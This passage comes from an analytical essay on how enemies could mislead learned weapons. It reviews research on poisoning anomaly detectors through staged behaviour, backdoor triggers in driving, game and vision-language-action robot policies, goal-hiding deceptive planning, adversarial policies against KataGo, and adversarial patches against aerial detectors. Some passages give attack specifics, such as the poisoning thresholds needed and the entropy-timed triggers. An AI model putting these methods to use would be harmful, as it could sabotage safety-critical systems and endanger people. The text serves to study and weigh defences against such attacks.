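Ordinary events fall outside the detector's accepted band once *m* passes 10. The condition 10 × *s* / (1 − *s*) > 10 simplifies to *s* > 1/2, so the enemy must supply more than half of all events. This threshold is the same for any band width, because the width appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. The update weight of 0.01 also cancels, and affects only how fast *m* moves.

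The one-half threshold depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them often helps the enemy:

- **Ordinary events are identical.** If half of them sit at −5 and half at +5, the detector starts flagging those at −5 as soon as *m* passes 5. That weakens the pull back, and the enemy needs only slightly more than a third of all events to make *m* rise without limit.
- **Staged and ordinary events arrive in random order.** On a quiet night, 101 staged events in a row would take *m* from 0 to 10.1. The enemy's share of the whole month's traffic could be tiny. Even with random order, a lucky run of staged events can push *m* over the line if the share is only a little under half.
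- **The enemy knows *m* and the width of the band.** Cautious staging at *m* + 5 raises the threshold to two thirds, while overshooting the edge has no effect on *m* because the detector discards flagged events.
- **Nobody reacts to the alarms.** Once *m* passes 10, the detector flags every ordinary event, which at a 60 percent share means 40 percent of everything it sees. A soldier would notice that quickly, but an unattended weapon might simply open fire.

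The detector learns only from unflagged events, a rule that was meant to protect it by keeping out strange data. Once the detector starts flagging ordinary events, however, the rule keeps those out too. If the detector also learned from flagged ordinary events, *m* would stall at 15 even with 60 percent of events staged.

### How much of the traffic an attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov proved general results for detectors of this type, which can measure many features at once. They express the attacker's progress as the distance the average has moved divided by the radius of the accepted ball. Suppose the attacker controls all new events and the detector starts with *n* examples. If the detector keeps every example, *i* staged events move the average by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. If it discards one example for each it adds, they can move the average by *i*/*n* radii. With *n* at 1,000,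 a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 staged events against the detector that keeps every example, but 3,000 against the one that discards them.

Forgetting lets a detector adapt when honest traffic changes, so designers can't simply give it up. Kloft and Laskov looked for a safer way to forget. Discarding the oldest example or a random one still let an attacker make steady progress. They had more hope for discarding the example most similar to the new one, since this preserves the variety of the data. In simulations with 100 starting examples and 500 staged ones, the attacker still made steady progress against that rule, and made it faster when the detector measured more features.

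The attacker does much worse if honest users supply most of the traffic. If he controls a share *s* of events and the detector keeps accepting all the honest ones, his average progress cannot exceed *s*/(1 − *s*) radii, the formula from the running-mean example. With 5 percent of the traffic, he can move the average by at most about 0.05 radii, however long he continues.

Some honest events fall outside the ball, and an attacker who pushes enough of them out can move the ball quickly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second condition: if the false-alarm rate passes a set limit, the operators restore a safe version and pause learning. With a limit of one false alarm in a thousand honest events, the 5 percent attacker can still move the ball only about 0.05 radii.

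The researchers tested the case of full control on 2,950 real web requests recorded at a German research institute. The detector learned from 250 of them. For each of 20 types of attack on web servers, they generated a series of poisoned requests and counted how many it took before the detector accepted the attack. The average shifted roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned requests, as the theory predicted.

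Staged behaviour would be harder to arrange on a road than on the web. Even on the web, some combinations of features do not correspond to any request a computer can send, and poisoned requests assembled from pieces of real ones were conspicuously long. Drivers are also limited by physics. To supply 60 percent of the traffic on a road that carries a thousand ordinary vehicles a day, an enemy would have to arrange 1,500 extra trips every day. It would need very few on a mountain track with five vehicles a day, or on a front line that only soldiers use.

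Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker always knows the exact state of the detector. This is fairly realistic on a network, where he can observe the same traffic and train a copy. An enemy can watch a road too, but he may not know which features the post measures or where its threshold is. The post's reactions may reveal this. A driver who approaches slightly faster each morning until the warning light comes on learns what speed triggers it.

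### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

Repetition has misled human observers too. Before Egypt attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Egyptian army repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal and called up reservists, then released them. When Egypt seemed to be preparing for war in the spring of 1973, Israel took costly precautions and no attack came. That autumn, Egypt presented its build-up for the attack as another exercise. The head of Israeli military intelligence still considered war improbable the day before it began.

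As in a benign demonstration, the earlier exercises really took place, and observers recorded them accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The Israeli analysts still noticed the troops mobilising, but explained it as an exercise. By contrast, once the running-mean detector's average has moved far enough, the detector no longer flags a mobilisation, so analysts have no alert to interpret.

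Historians also can't isolate the effect of the exercises. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and the official inquiry blamed this belief for much of the failure. The analysts might have dismissed the build-up even if they had never seen an exercise. In the running-mean example, by contrast, the effect of each staged event can be calculated.

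People can also change their minds because of one piece of evidence. A warning from a well-placed Egyptian source reached Israel in the early hours of 6 October, and the government began to mobilise before the attack. A detector that learns only from traffic on the road can't use a warning like this. If its average has passed 10, even a return to ordinary traffic won't correct it, because the detector discards every ordinary event.

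False alarms still burden people when the weapon is autonomous. Israel had paid for its precautions in the spring, which made another alert harder to justify. Soldiers who turn out for a speeding pickup every morning may raise the post's alert threshold themselves, so a demonstration can influence the operators even when the model is no longer being updated.

### Hiding a goal from an observer

An adversary may only need to conceal what he wants during a single operation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, studied this against an observer who infers goals, and gave a commander concealing the purpose of troop movements as an example. Their observer has a list of possible goals and calculates

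*P*(goal | behaviour) = exp(Δ) × *P*(goal) / *Z*

*P*(goal) is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the behaviour, and *Z* is again the divisor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Δ measures how badly the behaviour fits the goal. It is 0 if every step was the best one for that goal and becomes more negative with each step that wasn't.

At the checkpoint, the list might be "stop at the barrier", "ram the barrier" and "turn onto the farm track", all equally likely beforehand. A driver who keeps up his speed might score −3, 0 and −3, which gives ramming a probability of 91 percent. If he slows a little, the scores might be 0, −0.5 and −2. The probability of ramming then falls to 35 percent, and slowing has lost the driver only 0.5 units of reward.

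Liu and colleagues built two kinds of deceptive planner. Their ambiguity model chooses, from the actions that make progress towards the real goal, the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. Their irrationality model mixes honest actions with irrational ones. They tested both on a simple goal-recognition program and on 69 people who had reason to suspect deception. Both models hid the real destination better than honest behaviour did. The irrationality model hid it best but sacrificed more reward.

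The deception wore off as the observers saw more actions. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that every route has a last deceptive point, after which the traveller may as well head straight for the goal. For a weapon, the time remaining after that point is what matters. A commander moving troops between cities may reveal his target days in advance, while an attacker in a pickup may reveal it only in the last 20 metres.

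Vikram Krishnamurthy, an engineer at Cornell University, and his colleagues have studied a similar problem under the name inverse-inverse reinforcement learning. In their work, a radar performs slightly worse than it could so that an adversary watching its behaviour can't reliably work out its strategy.

Hiding a goal in this way doesn't corrupt what the observer has learned. Liu and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the possible rewards and sees only one journey. An adversary using benign demonstrations would teach the observer false rewards over many earlier journeys, for instance that people who take a certain road always want to reach the market. Liu and colleagues mention obstructing inverse reinforcement learning as a related problem, but their experiments don't address it.

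### Warnings and evidence from the battlefield

In 2019, the military researchers Kott and Stump warned about misleading examples. Some "might be a product of intentional deception by the enemy", while others mislead by accident, such as an unsuitable action that happens to succeed. A learning machine would have to recognise both. Kott and Stump suggest comparing different kinds of data as a check, so an enemy might have to stage radio traffic that matches the movement of his vehicles.

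Others have proposed poisoning as a weapon. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps major, argues that the United States should invest in ways to deceive enemy machine learning. One scenario is to place altered but correctly labelled pictures of military vehicles where an enemy will collect them for training. Strom also compared poisoning with evasion in 10,000 trials on simulated data. Getting a simple classifier to misjudge a chosen target took a change about 165 times as large when he altered a single training example as when he altered the target itself.

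Strom's result suggests that an enemy who can disguise an attack should usually do that instead of poisoning the data. But he used one poisoned example and a classifier with two features, so his result is weak evidence about a campaign of several hundred staged events. Staged events may also suit operations too big to disguise, such as moving an armoured column along the only road.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an enemy using staged behaviour to mislead a learning weapon in combat. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by an Israeli security think tank, Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of the four cases he presents as representative comes from a battlefield. The closest is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour changed rapidly in 2016 because of what users wrote to it. They needed no access to its code, although their messages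 were far from harmless.

No case has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred. There may have been no such weapon to deceive, and an army whose weapon failed this way might keep the failure secret or not recognise the cause. Investigators who examined the checkpoint after an attack would find working sensors, intact software and three months of accurate recordings of a pickup stopping every time.

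## Corrupted demonstrations and hidden triggers

The poisoned detectors described so far learned what normal traffic looks like. Researchers have also corrupted policies, which decide what a machine does. In most of these experiments, the attacker edits or adds recordings before training, which requires access that a driver on the road doesn't have.

### Damage that anyone can see

A policy can learn to land a simulated spacecraft from recorded demonstrations. An adversary who supplies those demonstrations could alter some of the steps to show the wrong thrust. If he alters enough of them, the lander will probably crash even in ordinary tests.

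The effect also depends on which steps the attacker alters. There is time to recover from a wrong burst of thrust high above the ground, but not from one just before touchdown.

One way to analyse the problem is as a game between the learner, who trains the policy, and the demonstrator, who supplies the recordings. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Suppose the learner checks a share *q* of the demonstrations before using them. A demonstrator who alters one gains *G* if it slips through and loses *L* if the learner catches it. Altering pays only if

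(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

so the learner can deter the demonstrator by checking at least *G* / (*G* + *L*) of the demonstrations. If the stakes are equal, half is enough. If the demonstrator has nine times as much to gain as to lose, the learner must check 90 percent. Checks of this kind don't deter staged behaviour at all, because the recordings are accurate and pass.

### What a backdoor adds

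Testers will notice a lander that keeps crashing, but a backdoor is harder to detect because it leaves ordinary performance intact. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) contrasts backdoors with conventional poisoning, which lowers a system's overall accuracy and so arouses suspicion. One of its examples is a backdoored face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as an administrator.

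A backdoor also gives an attacker more choice than evasion, in which he has to search for inputs that a particular finished model happens to handle badly. With a backdoor, he chooses the trigger and training teaches the model to respond to it, so he can pick something that is recognisable on camera from different angles and in different light. In 2019 the US Army Research Office and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a project called TrojAI to find ways of detecting backdoors.

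### A red square in a racing game

Kalra and colleagues planted a clean-label backdoor, one that leaves the recorded actions unchanged, in a simulated driving policy. The policy learned a racing game from 96-by-96-pixel images, and at each moment it could accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The demonstrations came from another program that had already mastered the game. The attacker could edit the stored images but had no control over the model later trained on them.

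The attacker added a red square, three pixels wide, to the top left corner of 5 percent of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, and left all the recorded actions unchanged. An inspector who compared each action with the road ahead would find that the demonstrator had good reason to accelerate.

The marked frames made up 2.31 percent of the data. After training, the policy accelerated in 96 percent of the frames that carried the square, compared with 31 percent without poisoning. Its average score in ordinary driving was 839, compared with 841 for a policy trained on clean data, a difference about as large as the statistical uncertainty. A patch of random noise, which is harder to spot than a red square, gave the attacker 80 percent control.

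Control over one action isn't always dangerous, since accelerating on a straight road may do no harm. Kalra and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a budget of 100 triggers and compared two ways of timing them. Random timing cut the average score only from 833 to 795. The other method used the policy's entropy, a measure of how undecided it is:

*H* = −Σ π(*a* | *o*) log π(*a* | *o*)

The sum runs over the five actions. *H* is 0 if the policy gives one action a probability of 1, and it is largest if all five are equally probable. The attacker used the trigger only when *H* was below 0.005 and the most probable action was not accelerating. An *H* that low means that the policy gave that action a probability above 99.9 percent. A sharp bend is a typical case, because only one action will keep the car on the road. With this timing, the average score fell to −4,732.

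The exact size of that fall is uncertain because the standard error was 1,179 over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 12,000 between runs. Even so, the average score under attack was more than four standard errors below the score without an attack. The noise patch did much less damage with the same timing, cutting the score from 858 to 577.

To time the attack this way, the attacker has to read the policy's action probabilities while it drives and insert the square into its camera image. An enemy with that much access to a weapon's software might not need a backdoor. Kalra and colleagues suggest that a physical object could serve as the trigger, but they didn't test one. An enemy might also time the attack without reading the probabilities, by watching for a sharp bend.

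### Why normal testing missed the fault

The policy drove well in ordinary tests, which measured its average score on roads without the red square. The two percentages imply that about 46 percent of all training frames showed acceleration, and 95 percent of those had no mark. The policy therefore had plenty of uncorrupted examples of when to accelerate.

The red square gave the policy an additional cue to accelerate. Behavioural cloning favours any pattern that makes the recorded actions more probable, and in the training data a red square always accompanied acceleration. The policy's score on unmarked roads held up until the attacker had marked 70 to 80 percent of the acceleration frames, and it collapsed at 100 percent. At that point the policy had no example of accelerating without the square, so it probably seldom accelerated on unmarked roads.

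Developers often test a policy on recordings they held back from training, but that wouldn't expose the fault either. The square never appears in clean recordings, and in recordings from the poisoned data it appears only where accelerating was correct, so the policy passes.

Testers could insert marks themselves, but they would have to guess which ones. Nine pixels with 16.7 million possible colours each allow about 10⁶⁵ patterns, even in one fixed position. Testers would not have to try them all, because many patterns may have similar effects. Gao and colleagues review methods for finding signs of a trigger in the data or the model. They concluded in 2020 that defence was far behind attack and that no single method stopped every backdoor.

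### Triggers made of movement

A trigger can also be a way of driving. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes an attack on models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. Self-driving cars use these predictions to plan their own route. At the checkpoint, such a model might predict whether the white pickup will stop.

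The trigger was a rare but physically possible pattern in a vehicle's recent movement. In the poisoned examples, the attacker paired this pattern with a malicious later path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. To make that path look natural, the attacker bent the lanes on the map stored with each example to fit it.

With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger worked against the most accurate model on one of the two datasets in 91 percent of cases. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the prediction error was more than a metre larger than a clean model's. In 95 percent of ordinary scenes, the error grew by less than half a metre. A defence that limits the influence of abnormal-looking examples during training lowered the attack's success rate only to 89 percent.

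Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe these examples as having clean labels, but the labels only look correct, because the later path is invented and the map is false. Someone who compared the stored map with the real road could discover the forgery. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), which studied attacks on the same type of model, concludes that standard performance measures can't reveal these attacks and advises companies to inspect their data by hand. Manual inspection might catch a bent lane, but it would do little against a genuine recording of a driver who slowed down.

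### Robots that follow instructions

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Developers train these models on large collections of demonstrations, some of which volunteers submit over the internet. A malicious volunteer can therefore supply poisoned recordings without breaking into any computer system.

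Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested this on a real robot arm that had to put a Lego brick on a black square. They added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones. In each, the instruction contained a trigger word, and the recorded movements sent the arm to one fixed position. The trained robot then failed in all 90 trials with the trigger word, whether it came at the start, in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although the training examples had it only at the start. Without the word, the robot succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning.

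The poisoning explains only part of this drop, because the trigger word also disturbed the unpoisoned robot, which succeeded in 28 percent of trials when the word appeared. The experiment covered one task and one robot. Bühler and Schutera note that poisoning 1 percent of a community collection of 22,900 episodes would take about 230 episodes, but leave open whether the attack would work at that scale.

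Making a robot fail is easier than making it carry out a task the attacker chooses. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three models with 4 percent of the training data poisoned. In simulation, backdoors that only disrupted the robot usually succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The team's own backdoor, which made the robot perform a whole sequence such as picking up an object and throwing it in the bin, succeeded an average of 58 percent of the time in simulation and in 50 percent of trials on a physical arm. The trigger combined an object in view with a phrase in the instruction.

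*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 78 percent across four models in simulation, with 1 percent of the data poisoned. In the best-known case, a robot completed the attacker's task in 86 percent of trials with the trigger and its proper task in 95 percent of trials without it. However, the attacker in this study knows the model's internal workings and controls how it learns. With the same share of data poisoned, the better of two earlier attacks that relied on ordinary training averaged about 15 percent. That figure is probably a better guide to what someone could achieve by slipping a few recordings into the training data.

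A trigger can be part of the robot's own state rather than a visible object or an odd word. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the position of the robot's arm at the start of a task, so an operator could check the camera image and the instruction without finding anything strange.

In the experiments by Bühler and Schutera, Li and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, the poisoned demonstrations show the robot doing something other than the instructed task, which an attentive inspector could notice. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) remove this clue in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* by exploiting a world model, a program that predicts how a scene will develop and can generate extra training data from real recordings.

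Rathbun and colleagues consider an attacker that sells demonstrations. The demonstrations look safe, and a robot trained directly on them would behave safely. But the attacker has changed the video frames by amounts too small to see, and these changes can make a world model generate dangerous demonstrations or a simulated world that favours the action the attacker wants. Rathbun and colleagues produced a complete backdoor in a policy that learned by trial and error, but only a proof of concept for vision-language-action models. The attacker also needs to know the world model's internal details.

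### An opponent who loses on purpose

Some attacks don't require edited recordings. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) showed in *BACKDOORL* that in two-player games, an opponent's moves can trigger a backdoor in the victim, which reduced the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percent. But the attacker had to control the victim's training to plant the backdoor.

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger using only legal game moves. The victim is a program that learns Atari games such as Boxing by reinforcement learning, trying different moves and repeating those that earn points. It practises against an opponent that its developers obtained from someone else. The opponent can't alter the victim's software, observations or score.

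The opponent normally plays to win, but now and then it stays still for four steps as a signal. If the victim also stays still for four steps, the opponent plays badly on purpose for a while and lets the victim score. Otherwise, the opponent goes back to playing properly. Over many games, the victim learns that standing still after the signal brings points. Another opponent who knows the signal can later use it to make the victim stop at a bad moment.

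When the chance of starting a signal during training was 3 percent, the signal later worked 31 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the game and the victim's design. Victims with a longer memory for earlier events were more vulnerable. In Boxing, the signal worked 91 percent of the time on one such victim, compared with 35 percent on a similar one without that memory. The average score of the victim with the longer memory fell from 83 to 13 when an opponent spent 30 percent of the time signalling.

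More practice against normal players removed only part of the fault. In the game Surround, 128,000 additional training steps reduced the signal's success rate from 83 to 70 percent. The attack did leave traces. In Pong, one victim averaged 15.3 points against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for one trained without an attack, a difference that a careful tester might have investigated.

### From edited data to staged behaviour

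The losing opponent comes closest to a benign demonstration, because its moves are legal, the points are real, and a record of the games would be accurate. But the attacker in the game has an advantage that an enemy on a road would lack, because the victim learns from points that the attacker can give it. A sentry post that copies soldiers receives no points from drivers. An enemy can only present it with situations, and what it learns depends on how the soldiers respond.

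For the same reason, the 2.31 percent in Kalra and colleagues' experiment is a poor estimate of how much behaviour an enemy would need to stage. Their attacker saw the recorded actions before choosing which frames to mark, so the red square always coincided with acceleration. A driver has to approach before knowing what the soldiers will do. If the soldiers wait nine times and switch on the warning light the tenth time, the link between that kind of approach and waiting is weaker. The square also occupied the same nine pixels in every marked frame, whereas a vehicle's appearance changes with angle and weather. Both differences suggest that staged behaviour would need to make up a larger share of the data.

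A policy can also learn a false cue from data that nobody has edited. At the checkpoint, the contractor's fast white pickups could act as a cue, much as the red square did. Locked storage and digital signatures would stop someone from painting squares on stored images, but they would not guard against the pickups, because those recordings are genuine.

Researchers could test this directly by having people drive past a camera while soldiers decide how to respond, training a policy on the unedited recordings, and counting how many staged approaches it takes to change the policy's behaviour. None of the experiments described here did this. The studies that edited data show how readily a policy learns a false cue, and the games show that an opponent can teach it one through the opponent's own actions, but neither shows how many approaches an enemy would need at a real checkpoint.

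## Exploiting what the system never observed

Poisoning and backdoors require an attacker to influence what a system learns. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and looks for situations it didn't cover. Freezing the model doesn't prevent this, and may help the attacker, because any weakness they find will remain.

### The Squad X trial

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained a detector to spot people approaching an infantry squad. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a trial of it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the system's robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted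 for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked holding a fir tree in front of him.

Scharre heard this anecdote second-hand from Phil Root, the army officer who had managed the Squad X programme at DARPA. The press accounts don't give the trial's date or report whether the detector still caught Marines who walked normally on the seventh day. If it didn't, the disguises may have made no difference. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype and that the next experiment had exceeded expectations in a much harder environment, but gave no figures (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). The system was also not an autonomous weapon. Root said in DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) that a human "would be involved in any lethal action".

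According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect "humans walking". If every person in the recordings was upright and walking, a rule that detects an upright shape with swinging legs fits the recordings as well as a rule that recognises people. The resulting failure is an example of distributional shift, in which a system receives data unlike its training data.

The Marines had supplied the training data, so they knew what was missing from it. An enemy would usually lack this advantage.

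An alarm for rare movements would probably have flagged a cardboard box creeping across a traffic circle, but it would miss an attacker who walked past like everyone else. Using both systems would miss fewer attackers but raise more false alarms.

### Opponents trained against a fixed policy

The Marines guessed what the detector would miss, but a computer can search for weaknesses systematically. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated robots that play physical games against each other. The victims had learned by playing earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers stopped each victim from learning further and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent could observe what the victim did but not how its software worked.

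Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Suppose the victim takes action *b* in situation *s* with probability π(*b* | *s*), and *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) is the probability that the game moves to situation *s*′ when the attacker takes action *a*. For the attacker, the probability of reaching *s*′ is then

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*b* | *s*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. As long as π stays fixed, so does *P*, and the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, like the floor. If the victim kept learning, the attacker's discoveries could go out of date, but he could then try to poison it.

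In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, which caused the runner's policy to make poor moves.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a constant, effectively blinding it. The blind runner beat the adversary 99 percent of the time but lost to the normal blocker 78 percent of the time. The adversary seldom stopped the blind runner physically, so it must have beaten the sighted runner mainly by influencing what that runner observed.

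Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win these games. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of them, although they won 30 to 50 percent of penalty shootouts. The attack worked less well when the rules restricted the adversary. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but two other victims did better against it than against normal opponents.

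These results suggest that a well-trained system may cope with most odd behaviour and still fail against odd behaviour optimised to defeat it. A victim retrained against the adversary learned to beat it, but a second search found a new adversary that won by physically getting in the victim's way.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger player might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's neural network about any position.

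The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise in time. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

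Finding the trick took up to 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. By Wang and colleagues' figures, that is at most about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, which a state could easily supply.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the second, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The third used a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's was to blame, but the new program also lost to ring attacks.

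The table gives win rates against the original program and against the first two defences. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and more search steps make it stronger.

| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
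| December 2023, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows come from different adversaries, so they don't allow a direct comparison of the defences. The defended programs reliably beat the attacks they had trained on but failed against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to handle. In the "different trick", which involved no ring, the adversary led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

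### Average and worst-case performance

Ordinary training and testing measure an average:

average error = Σ *P*(*x*) × error(*x*)

An attacker cares about the largest error he can cause, however rarely the situation that produces it normally occurs. Suppose a game-playing program has a fatal weakness that arises in one ordinary game in a million. A test of 10,000 ordinary games would miss it 99 times in 100, and repairing it would barely change the program's average result. But an opponent who can steer every game into that position will always win.

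KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect this contributed to the problem, since an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning does little to push a program into unfamiliar positions. A weapon trained only against its own army's idea of an enemy could be similarly unprepared for tactics outside that idea.

A robust Go program should be easy to build, because the rules are fixed and a player has few legal moves. An enemy on a battlefield has far more options, but he can't play thousands of practice games against a real weapon. To search for weaknesses this way, he would need a copy of the weapon's software and a realistic simulator. He might recover the software from wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did from the unencrypted computer at Zaporizhzhia. Practising against a similar program might also work, because the ring attack beat other Go programs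 without further training.

### Patterns that fool detectors from the air

Adversaries can also evade detection by changing how a target looks. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to confuse a detector. A computer starts with random colours, inserts the patch into photographs of vehicles, and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the detector's score. It then changes the pixels to lower the score, and repeats this with different angles and lighting so that the pattern has a chance of working outdoors.

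Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried this on three real cars. They put printed sheets on the roofs, or strips on the ground around the cars, and filmed from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. They report that the detector's confidence fell by 25 to 85 percent, depending on the car and conditions. In one case it fell from 0.914 to 0.288, below their detection threshold of 0.5.

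The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector and had optimised the patterns on pictures of the same street and car park. Some of the effect may have come from covering part of the car. When Du and colleagues added patches of random colours to stored photographs, scores fell by 22 to 51 percent, but they didn't film cars with random patches for comparison.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in the Californian desert in which a drone filmed a Jeep, mostly from about 120 metres. The researchers found their printed patches "entirely ineffective". They had made the patches using other sets of aerial and satellite images, which is closer to what an enemy would have to do. However, they warn that the test wasn't comprehensive and that they judged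 some of the results by eye.

The most recent test explains part of the difference. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals using only colours that their printer could reproduce. The main target was a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a category such as "vehicle". In simulated views from almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded in 69 percent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. At the resolution they designed for, each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so a decal two metres wide is about 36 pixels across. From higher up, the camera blurs more of the pattern.

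Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they tested real printed decals, but their test was too small to rule one out. The results are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 13.3 percent, which is above the overall rate of 12.1 percent in simulation. Even in simulation, the decals hardly affected four detectors that draw boxes around objects, beating a control decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points.

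The researchers also tested such patterns on 24 simulated pictures. A printable pattern made for each picture succeeded every time, but a single pattern meant for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42 percent of the pictures. An enemy would need a pattern of the general kind, because he can't know in advance exactly what picture a drone will take.

Indoor results tend to look better. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success for camouflage in a projector test, but the test had too few pictures to calculate the usual measure of accuracy. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale. Another weakness of these patterns is that people notice them easily. Leaving aside whether wearing such a pattern is lawful, a soldier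 who fools the software but stands out to a human observer may be worse off. *VFACamou* (2026) addresses this weakness in clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones.

For now, simple concealment is probably a greater problem for a weapon's designers than printed patterns meant to fool its detector, because covering a target with a tarpaulin requires no knowledge of the detector. Hartnett and colleagues point out that low-tech camouflage and decoys already exist, so a printed pattern matters only if it works better than they do.

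### When evasion changes the next model

Evasion and poisoning overlap once developers retrain a system on what it recorded in use. Suppose enemy soldiers discover that the detector at a checkpoint ignores anyone who crawls. They crawl past it every night for three months, and developers then train the next version on the recordings.

The crossings themselves are evasion, because the soldiers exploit a gap that already exists. Their effect on the next version depends on whether analysts recognise the soldiers in the recordings. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 low, slow shapes, of which 900 are animals and 100 are soldiers, and the post raises an alert when it estimates more than a 5 percent chance that a shape is a person. If the analysts label every soldier correctly, the new model estimates a 10 percent chance for such shapes and starts raising alerts, so the crossings have helped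 to repair the gap. If the analysts find only 20 soldiers and label the other 80 as animals, the model estimates a 2 percent chance and keeps ignoring crawling soldiers.

The soldiers in the second outcome may have wanted only to get past, not to influence what the system learns, even though the result looks like poisoning. One test is whether they would have done the same if the model had stopped learning. Soldiers who needed to cross would have crawled anyway, so they were evading the system. A commander is poisoning the data if he sends people to crawl past only so that the next version will treat crawling as harmless. A single crossing can also serve both purposes.

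Developers can correct mislabelled data without knowing the motive. The recordings label the 80 missed soldiers wrongly, so analysts who later learn of the crossings can correct those labels. That wouldn't work for the pickup that stopped at the barrier every morning, because its labels were already correct.

KataGo's developer could learn from attacks because the program visibly lost, but there is no such signal when a sentry post misses someone. Analysts who check only what the software has identified, as in the published account of Maven, would find false alarms more readily than misses. To know which recordings to relabel, the developers of the checkpoint's detector would need other evidence of the crossings, such as data from a second sensor or tracks found by a patrol.

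## Does exploitability count against fielding learned weapons?

An army could accept that an enemy can mislead a learned weapon and still want to use it. Every weapon has weaknesses, and soldiers make mistakes too. To show that exploitability is a reason not to field these weapons, critics need five premises:

1. The weapon's judgement depends on behaviour it has observed.
2. An enemy can shape that behaviour.
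3. Developers can't reliably find or undo the enemy's influence before soldiers use the weapon.
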